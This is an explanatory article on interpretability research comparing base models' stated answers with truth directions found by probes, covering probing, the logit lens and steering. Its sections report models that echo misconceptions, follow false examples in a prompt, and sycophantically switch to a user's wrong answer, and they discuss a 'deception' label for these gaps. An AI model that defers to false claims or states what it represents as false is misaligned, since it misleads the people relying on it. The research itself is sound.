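# Gaps between what base language models answer and what their internal states represent as true

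## What is the gap between a base model's answers and its internal representation of truth?

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers turn base models into chat assistants through post-training, which is further training on instructions, human preferences or rewards. Given a question, a base model continues the text, perhaps with an answer or with more questions, as in a quiz.

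Researchers can get a verdict on a factual claim from a base model in two ways. They can query the model and read the answer from its output, or they can probe it by training a small classifier to sort true statements from false ones using the numbers the network computes internally. The two verdicts sometimes differ, and the gap is the resulting difference in accuracy. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found in *Cognitive Dissonance* that the classifier was more accurate in all six comparisons they ran on two base models, by margins from under one percentage point to more than twenty.

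### From a prompt to an answer

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to the vector rather than replacing it. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward block transforms what has accumulated, and both add their results to the running sum. A hidden state is the value of that sum for one token after one layer. A ten-token question in a model with thirty layers therefore produces three hundred hidden states, and "the" internal state refers to one of them or an average of several.

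Only the last token's state at the last layer, one of the three hundred states, feeds the next prediction directly. The model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to each logit and divides each result by the total, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one.

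Liu and colleagues illustrate querying with the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The correct answer is "no", since Sting is a musician who was once the singer of The Police. Suppose that the prompt puts "Answer:" after the question and that the model computes hypothetical logits of 4 for "yes" and 3 for "no". The logit margin, the first minus the second, is +1. If probabilities are normalized over only these two tokens, "yes" gets $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 0.73, and the query returns the wrong answer. It would return "no" if the margin fell below zero.

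Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write the margin as

$$m = u^\top h_L$$

where $h_L$ is that final hidden state (after a rescaling step) and $u$ is the unembedding vector for one answer token minus the vector for the other. So the margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in a single hidden state, and with two permitted answers only its sign counts. Whatever the earlier layers worked out about Sting has to fit through that. Information can drop out here because the weights in $u$ pass over it, or because of a threshold offset, where the margins rank the questions sensibly but nearly all lie on the same side of zero.

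### Why a base model has no single stated answer

The "yes" in that example depends a good deal on how the person running the query worded the prompt, which two labels they chose, and their decision to compare the labels' scores. If they had instead sampled one of the two tokens according to its probability, they would have gotten "no" about one time in four. The most likely next token in the whole vocabulary might have been neither label.

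The method used to extract a base model's answers can substantially change its test score. In 2023, users of a public ranking noticed that LLaMA-65B, a base model with 65 billion parameters, scored well below its published result on MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains that three programs for running the test were in circulation, with small differences in their prompts and a larger one in how they extracted an answer. The original program compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, and LLaMA-65B scored 0.636. The second let the model write and checked whether it wrote the right letter, which gave a score of 0.637. The third compared the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, which gave 0.488. Under the third program, LLaMA-65B scored below Falcon-40B, another base model, which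 it beat comfortably under the other two.

The close agreement between the first two programs is partly luck. Hugging Face gives a hypothetical biology question on which the model ranks the correct letter above the other three, but ranks the word "Zygote" higher still as a continuation. The model scores a point if the program compares only the four letters, but not if it lets the model write its own answer.

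The evidence suggests that no single answer format best shows what a model can do on every test. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families on eight tests, each given in two formats. In the lettered format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the model scores the text of each option as a continuation. On MMLU, average accuracy was 63.6% in the lettered format and 40.1% in cloze. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the likeliest next event in a short scene, it was 34.4% in the lettered format (guessing would earn 25%) and 70.8% in cloze. Adding up to ten worked examples to the prompt narrowed these differences but often didn't close them. Lee and colleagues hypothesize that cloze works better on HellaSwag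 because continuing a scene resembles pretraining text more than choosing a letter does, which seems plausible.

With small base models, the format can affect which model looks better. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared six Norwegian base models of 2 billion parameters that differed only in their training text, using two reasonable setups. One used the cloze format and counted correct answers. The other used letters, averaged the probability of the correct one, and combined the tests differently. The two final rankings were largely reversed (a rank correlation of −0.6), and the top model in one was last in the other. Qian and colleagues also explain that a bare question is a poor test of a base model because a short prompt leaves it unclear what kind of text should follow. A few solved examples reduce that ambiguity, but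 the layout still matters. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, gave LLaMA-2-13B solved examples and still moved its accuracy by up to 76 points with formatting changes that didn't alter the meaning.

Post-trained models are also sensitive to wording, but evaluators can ask them a question and read the reply. With base models, evaluators often score candidate answers by the probability the model assigns to each. *Global PIQA* (2025), a commonsense test in more than a hundred languages, uses this method for base models but has instruction-tuned models write a reply. Comparing the two kinds of model can therefore mean comparing results from different measuring methods.

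A model's stated answer always depends on the prompt and the decoding rule, so a bad answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared prompting models for judgements about language with directly measuring the probabilities the models assigned to the relevant strings. They found that the direct measurements were the better guide, and concluded that a failed prompt does not prove that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

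### What a probe computes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state, passed through a function that squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function. The researcher interprets $p$ as the probability that the statement is true.

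To fit the weights, Liu and colleagues ran each question through the model with a candidate answer. They took the last token's hidden state from the last layer and fitted $w$ and $b$ so that correct pairs scored high and incorrect ones low, leaving the language model unchanged. They then tested the probe on pairs not used in the fitting. The correctness labels come from the dataset, so the fitting relies on human judgement of what is true. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, tries to do without that judgement. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that the resulting score depends on the probe and the labelled data as well as the model.

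Like the logit margin, the probe is a weighted sum over a hidden state. Pretraining and the choice of answer labels determine the margin's weights, and its cut-off is zero. For the probe, the researcher fits both the weights and the cut-off (set by $b$) to the truth labels, and can take the hidden state from any layer.

### Accuracy, AUC and calibration

Suppose a query or a probe gives each of six statements a score for "true". The three true statements get 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the three false ones get 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60.

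Accuracy is the share of statements the method classifies correctly at a given cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the method labels all six statements true, so its accuracy is 50%, no better than chance. With a cut-off of 0.68, it classifies five of the six correctly, or 83%.

AUC does not depend on the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There are nine such pairs here, and the true statement scores higher in eight of them (the exception is a true statement at 0.70 and a false one at 0.80), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Subtracting 0.2 from every score would not change the AUC.

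A method is calibrated if its scores match how often statements are true, so about 70% of statements that score 0.7 should be true. The six scores average 0.77, but only half of the statements are true, so the method is overconfident. A method that gave every statement 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated on this set but useless for telling true statements from false ones.

Mixing these measures can make a gap look larger than it is. Villuri and colleagues showed a small post-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 candidate conclusions to logical arguments, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed. The model answered YES 1,200 times, for an accuracy of 50%. A probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964 on argument structures absent from its training data. It is tempting to set 50% beside 0.96, but the figure comparable with the first is the probe's accuracy, 89.8%. (The base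 version of the same model also answered YES nearly every time.)

### The gap as a difference between two measurements

For one model, one set of items and one measure $S$, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = S(\text{probe}) - S(\text{query})$$

Liu and colleagues report results for GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions people typed into a search engine, querying was 61.8% accurate and probing 62.5%. On CREAK, a set of true and false claims written by crowdworkers, querying was 50.4% accurate and probing 71.0%. The same model's gap was therefore 0.7 percentage points on one set of items and 20.6 on the other.

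The larger gap, on CREAK, could be due to either GPT-J or the prompt, since the query's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues used one prompt template per experiment. They tried other formats and saw no striking changes, but thought it likely that better prompts existed, especially for CREAK, and that these would substantially change the pattern. The gap is also an average over items, so even when it is positive, the query may be right and the probe wrong on many questions.

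### Decodable, used, known

Suppose that a probe on GPT-J's hidden states returns "no" for Sting, reliably, and does as well on thousands of similar questions. What has the researcher learned? That the information is decodable: a simple function of the hidden state recovers it. (Failure would have taught less, since a different probe might have succeeded.)

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model does not use. Belinkov objects that the researcher fits the probe in a separate step that no longer involves the model's original task. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, add that a hidden state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as changing the hidden state and observing the output. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026)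 uses interventions on models that process both images and text. Its probes predict from the prompt's hidden states whether the coming answer will be valid, but the paper does not treat their AUC as evidence that the model has already solved the problem internally.

Villuri and colleagues define "knows" as the degree to which a linear classifier can predict the truth from a hidden state. This makes knowledge measurable but equates it with decodability, and the everyday sense of "knows" includes much more. Liu and colleagues use the label "deception", taken from earlier work, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the query is confidently wrong. They warn that this pattern would be necessary, but not sufficient, for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another.

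## Why would a base model represent a truth and then write something false?

A base model can represent a truth and write something false without choosing to, because it is trained to predict text whether or not the text is true. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which for each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose 70% of the training sentences that begin "If you smash a mirror, you will have" end with "seven years of bad luck". The average loss on these sentences is lowest when the model gives the superstition a probability of 0.7, whatever else its hidden states represent.

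Information about what is true still helps with prediction, since a lot of text is accurate. Pretraining can therefore build a representation of truth and also teach the model to write falsehoods wherever falsehoods are likely. (Some wrong answers have a duller cause, such as a threshold offset.)

### How truth can become a direction

A model could store facts one at a time, without a single internal direction that marks statements in general as true or false. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that such a direction appears because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. If a page calls the moon landing a hoax, its next claim is more likely to be false too, so a model that tracks the page's reliability can better predict that claim.

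They looked for this clustering in news articles in which annotators had labelled the events. About 2.1% of the events with a definite label were "certain-false", and two events from the same article were both certain-false about twice as often as expected by chance. This seems like weak support, because the label marks events described as not having happened, and an accurate article can include many of those.

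The toy model reduces the idea to sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Germany Berlin". Each subject has one correct attribute. With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise the generator draws both at random. Checking the first attribute therefore makes the second easier to predict. With many possible attributes, the saving in loss approaches

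$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

which is one bit when half the sequences are true and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

The network has one attention layer, which averages information from the tokens so far, and a normalization step, which divides the resulting vector by its length. Suppose for simplicity that all the learned weights equal 1. The token "France" then contributes +1 on a coordinate for "Paris" and −1 on a coordinate for "France". The token "Paris" contributes the reverse, so the two cancel after "France Paris". After "France Rome", the sum is Paris − France + Italy − Rome, a vector of length 2, because none of the terms cancel.

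The next word, "Germany", adds a push toward "Berlin", and the model then divides the vector by its length. After the true pair, the vector is shorter, so the division leaves a larger push toward "Berlin", which the softmax turns into a confident prediction. After "France Rome", the vector is longer, and the leftover push toward "Paris" is as strong as the push toward "Berlin".

The division in the normalization step also lets a linear probe detect truth. A coordinate that starts with the same value in every sequence, such as the one marking a token's position, comes out larger after a true pair than after a false one, so a threshold on that coordinate separates the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalization step, no linear classifier could separate them at the first attribute.

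In this model, the truth signal is useful because it makes the correct answer less likely after a falsehood, so representing the truth and writing something false are parts of one mechanism. Under an earlier explanation, the persona hypothesis, models infer from a writer's style how truthful the text will be, but the toy data contain no stylistic cues.

In a version with 512 subjects, where every weight was trainable and 99% of sequences were true, the network memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches. It then gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false sequences. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, around when this probability fell. The direction appeared later with 99.9% true sequences and never appeared with 100%.

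Real models match the toy model only in part. Ravfogel and colleagues tested saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a base model, on factual sentences that followed either true or false ones. At step 1,000, the model completed 0.6% of the facts correctly, and a probe for whether the context was true had an AUC of 0.47. At step 10,000 the figures were 54.7% and 0.67, and at the final step, 143,000, they were 87.5% and 0.83. The probe improved well before memorization levelled off, so the two phases overlapped. They also found no sign that normalization created the separation between true and false contexts, which built up gradually over many layers. The toy model shows that next-token prediction can be enough to produce a truth direction, but it probably doesn't show how large models produce one.

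Its prediction about behaviour was better supported. In the base model Llama-3-8B, on sentences about which language a person speaks, the correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average "true" and average "false" hidden states at layer 11 tended to raise the correct answer's probability, even after false context, which is evidence that this direction affects the output.

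### Imitating misconceptions

In the toy model, "true" only means "the attribute that usually follows this subject in the training data". If a myth is more common in text than its correction, a signal that tracks this could mark the myth as true.

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions in 38 categories to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false answers that are likely given the training text. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. They tested three families of base models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J, along with UnifiedQA, a model fine-tuned to answer questions. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" passed.

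Larger models were generally less truthful. With the default prompt, 37.0% of answers from the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 were truthful, compared with 20.4% from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the share fell from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion. A human participant with internet access answered truthfully 94% of the time.

Part of the decline comes from small models giving vague or irrelevant answers that happen not to be false. The share of GPT-3 answers that were both true and informative rose with size, from 14.2% to 18.2%. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where small models couldn't benefit from being vague.

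The questions might also have been biased against the largest GPT-3 model, since Lin and colleagues kept 437 of them after seeing it fail. But larger GPT-Neo/J models also did worse than smaller ones, even though they weren't used to select the questions. When Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so awkward phrasing probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

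The downward trend did not hold for the next models that outside groups tested. On the multiple-choice version, scores rose again at the largest sizes for InstructGPT, a model from Anthropic, and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter base model whose developers had filtered its training text more heavily. The improvement with size was slow, and the scores of Anthropic's model still fell with size without the prompt its developers had trained into the weights. But Gopher's result suggests that larger base models need not be less truthful.

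*TruthfulQA* is limited evidence for a gap between representation and output because it measures only outputs. The model that produced the arthritis warning may have had the correct answer in its hidden states, or it may have learned only the myth. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that it would be hard to tell which with the interpretability methods of the time.

Prompting gives a little evidence on this question. A prompt that in effect told the largest GPT-3 to be careful and truthful raised its share of truthful answers from 20.4% to 58.1%. Most of that gain came from non-committal answers, though, and the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

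### Imitating a false context

A misleading prompt allows a cleaner test, because researchers can compare the same model on the same task with and without the falsehoods. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models 14 text classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each prompt included up to 40 examples with answers. The answers were either all correct or all wrong in a consistent way, such as labeling every positive sentence "negative" and every negative sentence "positive". They tested eight base models, from 410 million to 20 billion parameters, and three instruction-tuned models.

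The base model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrong examples than with 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it increasingly picked the specific wrong label the examples had taught, so it was copying the pattern rather than just making random errors. Halawi and colleagues judged each label's probability against its median over the dataset, which should remove most of any threshold offset.

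The study used the logit lens to follow the answer through the network. This method applies the model's own final normalization and unembedding matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. It needs no trained probe. In GPT-J's early layers, accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples. On all but two datasets, accuracy diverged between layers 13 and 14, then improved with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones.

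Cutting off the layers after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7% when the examples in its prompt were wrong. When the examples were correct, the same cut lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points. The gain with wrong examples was much smaller in two other base models, at 2.7 points for GPT2-XL and 0.9 for GPT-NeoX, with standard errors of about 1.5 points on each accuracy. But Llama-2-7B did better on all 14 datasets when stopped after layer 19.

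The late attention heads account for nearly all of the effect in GPT-J. (An attention block contains several heads, each with its own pattern of which earlier tokens to draw on.) Removing only those heads gave 47.6%, while removing only the late feed-forward blocks gave 38.0%. Halawi and colleagues then looked for what they call false induction heads. Given a new input, such a head attends to the labels of earlier examples from the same class and makes those labels more likely. They picked the five strongest candidates using a toy task of sorting words into plants, sports and animals. Setting those five heads to zero narrowed the accuracy gap by an average of 38.9% on the 14 real tasks, whereas removing five random heads barely helped.

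That leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples show addition with every sum off by one, and identifies two more groups of heads that take part in handling false examples.

GPT-J's final answers were arguably not errors, because forty consistent examples define a new labelling rule and a good text predictor should continue it. Halawi and colleagues partly addressed this objection by replacing "positive" and "negative" with the arbitrary labels "A" and "B" on one sentiment task. Stopping early then no longer beat chance, so the middle layers' advantage had depended on what the original label words meant. GPT-J therefore seems to have often computed an answer from the labels' ordinary meaning and later replaced it with the one the prompt favoured. This is better evidence than a successful probe would be, since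 the logit lens reads the hidden state along the same directions that the model uses to pick its output.

### What post-training changes

For some models and facts, post-training brings less of a base model's knowledge into its answers, even though developers post-train models partly so that they answer questions well. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, compared four base models with their instruction-tuned versions on recalling the areas of 100 places, such as lakes. They tried several wordings, sampled 8 to 12 answers to each, and counted the most frequent answer as correct if it was within 5% of the true figure. The base models completed a sentence like "The area of X is". The tuned models answered both in their chat format and with the same kind of unfinished sentence.

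| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, chat | Tuned, completion | Correct in at least one sample, base → tuned chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 88% | 59% | 58% | 95% → 69% |
| gemma-3-12b | 72% | 37% | 32% | 84% → 47% |
| gemma-2-27b | 72% | 64% | 64% | 82% → 77% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 71% | 63% | 66% | 90% → 87% |

The tuned gemma-3-27b still scored lower with the completion prompt, so the chat format can't explain the drop. The percentages are a little too high, because Khalil and Mourad chose each model's best wording on the same 100 places they used to test it. They also ran a fuller system on six kinds of fact, changing only the weights. On its scale from 0 to 1, the tuned weights lowered the score by 0.085 for both Gemma 3 models and by 0.016 for Mistral-Nemo, and did not lower it for gemma-2-27b. The loss therefore depends on how developers tuned each model.

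Khalil and Mourad interpret the Gemma 3 result as forgetting, but their data don't show whether it is. A correct figure that never appears in a dozen samples may be gone from the weights, or it may have become a very unlikely output while remaining decodable from the hidden states. Probes might have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Khalil and Mourad didn't train any.

Post-training can also strengthen a model's tendency to follow a false claim in its prompt. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice science questions that a model answers correctly until the user endorses a wrong option. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer in response to at least one wrong opinion on 32.8% of the questions it had reliably answered correctly.

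To find the responsible heads, they copied one head's output from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, and measured how far the answer moved back. Heads up to layer 16 carried a reference to the option the user had named. Later heads retrieved the answer, which was the user's option when an opinion was present. Unlike in GPT-J, the logit lens showed no visible early lead for the correct option that later layers overturned at the position where the model answers. All four options stayed near chance up to layer 16, and then the user's wrong option rose.

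Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version, Llama-3.1-8B. "I believe" presupposes a conversation between a user and an assistant, so they inserted a bare "The answer is (B)" in both models' prompts instead. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest opinion heads and nine of their ten strongest retrieval heads. Most of these heads evidently took on their roles during pretraining.

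Post-training mainly made the opinion heads' effects stronger. The ten strongest opinion heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the original answer. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the heads were chosen by their effect in the tuned model. Across all the early heads, a fitted line put the tuned model's effects at about 1.33 times the base model's, compared with 1.01 times for the retrieval heads.

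The stable retrieval heads don't necessarily conflict with Gemma 3's lost areas, because the two studies tested different things. Chen and colleagues included the correct answer among the options in the prompt, and compared the models only on questions that both could answer without the false claim. Their sample would therefore have excluded any fact that post-training had made Llama unable to retrieve.

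## How is a truth direction found with labelled examples, and does the model use it?

Researchers usually find a truth direction by fitting a linear probe to the hidden states of labelled statements. The probe's weights give the direction. To test whether the model uses this direction, researchers shift the hidden states along it and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Choosing the statements, the token and the layer

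The statements need clear labels, and ideally the true and false ones differ only in truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 statements on six topics for *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. For five topics, they took facts from tables and made false statements by swapping in a value from another row, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For the sixth, general science, ChatGPT wrote facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

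Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simpler sentences built from fixed templates, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". For the false statements, they sampled each country in proportion to how often it appeared in the true ones. Otherwise a probe could score well just by learning that sentences ending in "China" are usually true.

The next step is to choose which token and layer to take the hidden state from. Marks and Tegmark narrowed this down by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of the model into another. They gave LLaMA-2-13B, a base model, two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true. Copying hidden states one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run showed which ones moved the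 model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE".

Three groups of hidden states had a large effect. The first was at the city's name and probably represents the city. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The third was at the statement's last word and full stop, where one would expect information about the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark therefore used the hidden state at the full stop, from layer 15 in this model.

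A simpler method is to try several layers and keep the one where the probe is most accurate, as Azaria and Mitchell did with five layers. *LUMOS* (2026), which still uses their method, chooses the layer using a separate development set so that the choice doesn't inflate the reported score.

### Fitting the direction

Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the labels most probable. With $y_i = 1$ for a true statement and 0 for a false one, it minimizes

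$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i=\sigma(w^\top h_i+b)$$

Marks and Tegmark also used a method that needs no optimization. It takes the average hidden state of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average for the false ones, $\mu^-$:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-, \qquad p=\sigma(\theta^\top h)$$

A mass-mean probe uses hidden states that have been centred so that their overall average is zero. Its class-mean direction is $\theta$.

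The two methods can give different directions. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. A true statement adds (1, 0) to it, and a false one subtracts (1, 0). An unrelated feature, such as whether the statement mentions a famous place, adds or subtracts (2, 2).

| Statement | Hidden state | First number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous place | (3, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| True, obscure place | (−1, −2) | −1 | 1 |
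| False, famous place | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |
| False, obscure place | (−3, −2) | −3 | −1 |

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the class-mean direction is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction in which truth moves the hidden state. But it classifies poorly here because the unrelated feature also affects the first number, and a cut-off at zero gets only two of the four statements right. Logistic regression gives the direction (1, −1), which cancels the unrelated feature and gets all four right, but is 45 degrees away from the direction that represents truth.

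When the test statements come from the same source as the training statements, Marks and Tegmark correct for this by using $\sigma(\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}h)$, where the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the hidden states vary around their own class mean. If other features add a variance of 1 to each number in the example, the corrected weights point along (5, −4), close to the logistic regression answer. The uncorrected $\theta$ can still serve as a guess at how the model represents truth.

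### Testing on new statements

A probe with thousands of weights can learn quirks of its training set, so its accuracy is informative only on statements it hasn't seen, preferably of a different kind. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, using two base models, OPT-6.7B and LLaMA-2-7B, each with 32 layers. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it did not produce a single direction as a linear probe would.

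On OPT-6.7B, the classifier averaged 71% accuracy at its best layer, the 20th, and 64% at the last layer. Prompting the same model with a few labelled examples gave about 54%. Azaria and Mitchell had set the cut-off for that test at the model's average score, which should remove most of any overall bias towards "true" or "false". The same kind of classifier trained on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, also got 54%, so the wording of the statements alone probably doesn't explain the 71%.

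The classifier reached 83% accuracy on LLaMA-2-7B, ranging from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell compared the classifier with prompting only on OPT-6.7B, so the LLaMA-2-7B result is evidence that truth can be decoded from the model's internal states, but not that there is a gap between those states and the model's answers.

Their classifier was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. Accuracy was at most 64% with the usual cut-off of 0.5, and 71% after they fitted the cut-off to some of those sentences. *Truth is Universal* (2024) notes that the classifier also failed on negated statements.

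Marks and Tegmark tested whether probes transfer between less similar topics, using the LLaMA-2 base models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and the reverse form ("smaller than"), then tested the probes on claims about what Spanish words mean. For the two larger models, accuracy was above 95% with every method they used to fit the probe. A cue specific to numbers probably couldn't produce that result.

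A probe could work on both topics by detecting a cue they share, such as how probable the text is. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to separate likely from unlikely continuations of text that made no factual claims. It did well on the Spanish statements, where true statements are also the probable ones, but worse than chance on some datasets where true statements are the improbable ones. For example, LLaMA-2-70B ranks "France" as the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the statement false. The truth probes were therefore detecting something beyond probability.

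### Probe accuracy and generation accuracy

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared a probe's accuracy with that of the model's own writing. They paired *TruthfulQA*'s misconception questions with their reference answers, labelled each of the 5,918 pairs true or false, and ran them through LLaMA-7B, a base model. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of each attention head at the last token. Many of these probes scored near chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy. A single probe on all the heads together did only slightly better, at 84.4%.

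Li and colleagues report a difference of 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and generation accuracy. It isn't clear how they got this number. The model wrote truthful answers to 31.6% of the questions, about 52 points below the best probe's accuracy.

Neither figure measures the gap well, because the probe judges a supplied answer while the model has to produce its own. Calling every answer false would score about 56% on the probe's task, since the dataset has more false answers than true ones, and the model's task has no comparable baseline. Measuring the gap properly would require asking the model to judge the same question-answer pairs, or using the probe to choose among answers that the model also ranks.

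### Adding and removing a direction

The example with two numbers also shows how a model could leave decodable information unused. Suppose the later layers use only the second number, which depends on whether the place is famous and not on whether the statement is true. The model's answer would then not depend on truth either, even though a probe could perfectly separate the true statements from the false ones.

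To test whether the model uses a direction $\theta$, a researcher can add it with strength $\alpha$, or remove it, and let the remaining layers run on the new hidden state:

$$h'=h+\alpha\theta \qquad\text{or}\qquad h'=h-\frac{\theta^\top h}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta$$

In the example, adding (2, 0) turns (1, 2) into (3, 2), which is the hidden state of a true statement about a famous place. If the answer changes, the later layers respond to that direction. Removing the direction (2, 0) sets the first number to zero in all four hidden states, so no linear probe can tell true from false. If the answer then gets worse, the model normally uses the direction. (Removing the logistic regression direction instead would leave some of the difference between the class means.) Both tests need a control, such as a random direction of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can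 disturb a model's output.

Marks and Tegmark tested addition and subtraction. The prompt showed two Spanish words with translations, labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then a third translation for the model to label. They added the direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true. With $D$ as the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), the effect on false statements is

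$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}}-D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}}-D_{\text{false}}}$$

A score of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The table gives this score and its counterpart for true statements. None of the directions came from Spanish data.

| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false → true | 13B, true → false | 70B, false → true | 70B, true → false |
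|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations | Class means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Class means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

This is good evidence that the later layers respond to the direction, at least when the model is prompted to judge whether a statement is true. It is weaker evidence about ordinary answers, given without such a prompt.

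The class-mean direction had much larger effects in the 13B model, although the probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Part of the difference may come from the size of the shift. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that the probe would give the shifted average false statement the same score as the average true one. This usually gives a shorter vector for logistic regression. In the two-number example, that vector would be (1, −1), with a length of 1.4, compared with 2 for the class-mean direction.

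The direction found from likely text does not classify truth reliably, yet adding it moved false statements most of the way to TRUE. This may be because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish statements, but Marks and Tegmark left the question open. So a successful intervention does not establish that the direction represents truth.

### Steering what the model writes

Li and colleagues tried to change what the model writes. They picked the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes and added $\alpha\sigma\theta$ to each head's output at every token the model generated. Here $\theta$ is the head's truth direction, $\sigma$ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

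Pushing LLaMA-7B's activations along class-mean directions raised its share of truthful answers from 31.6% to 45.1%, compared with 36.3% for logistic regression directions and 32.3% for random ones. The class-mean directions also raised the score that requires answers to be informative as well as truthful, from 30.5% to 42.3%. Directions learned on *TruthfulQA* helped a little on other tests too, for example raising MMLU accuracy from 35.7% to 40.2%. The pushes so seem to have affected something relevant to correctness, though stronger ones also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often.

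The effect was larger in two instruction-tuned versions of the same model. The share of truthful answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6% in Alpaca and from 55.6% to 88.6% in Vicuna.

For the base model LLaMA-7B, putting worked examples in the prompt did at least as well as steering. When Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the questions, prompting gave 49.5% truthful answers and steering gave 49.1%. On the score that also counts informativeness, prompting got 49.5% and steering got 43.5%. A better prompt may therefore have brought out much of what steering did.

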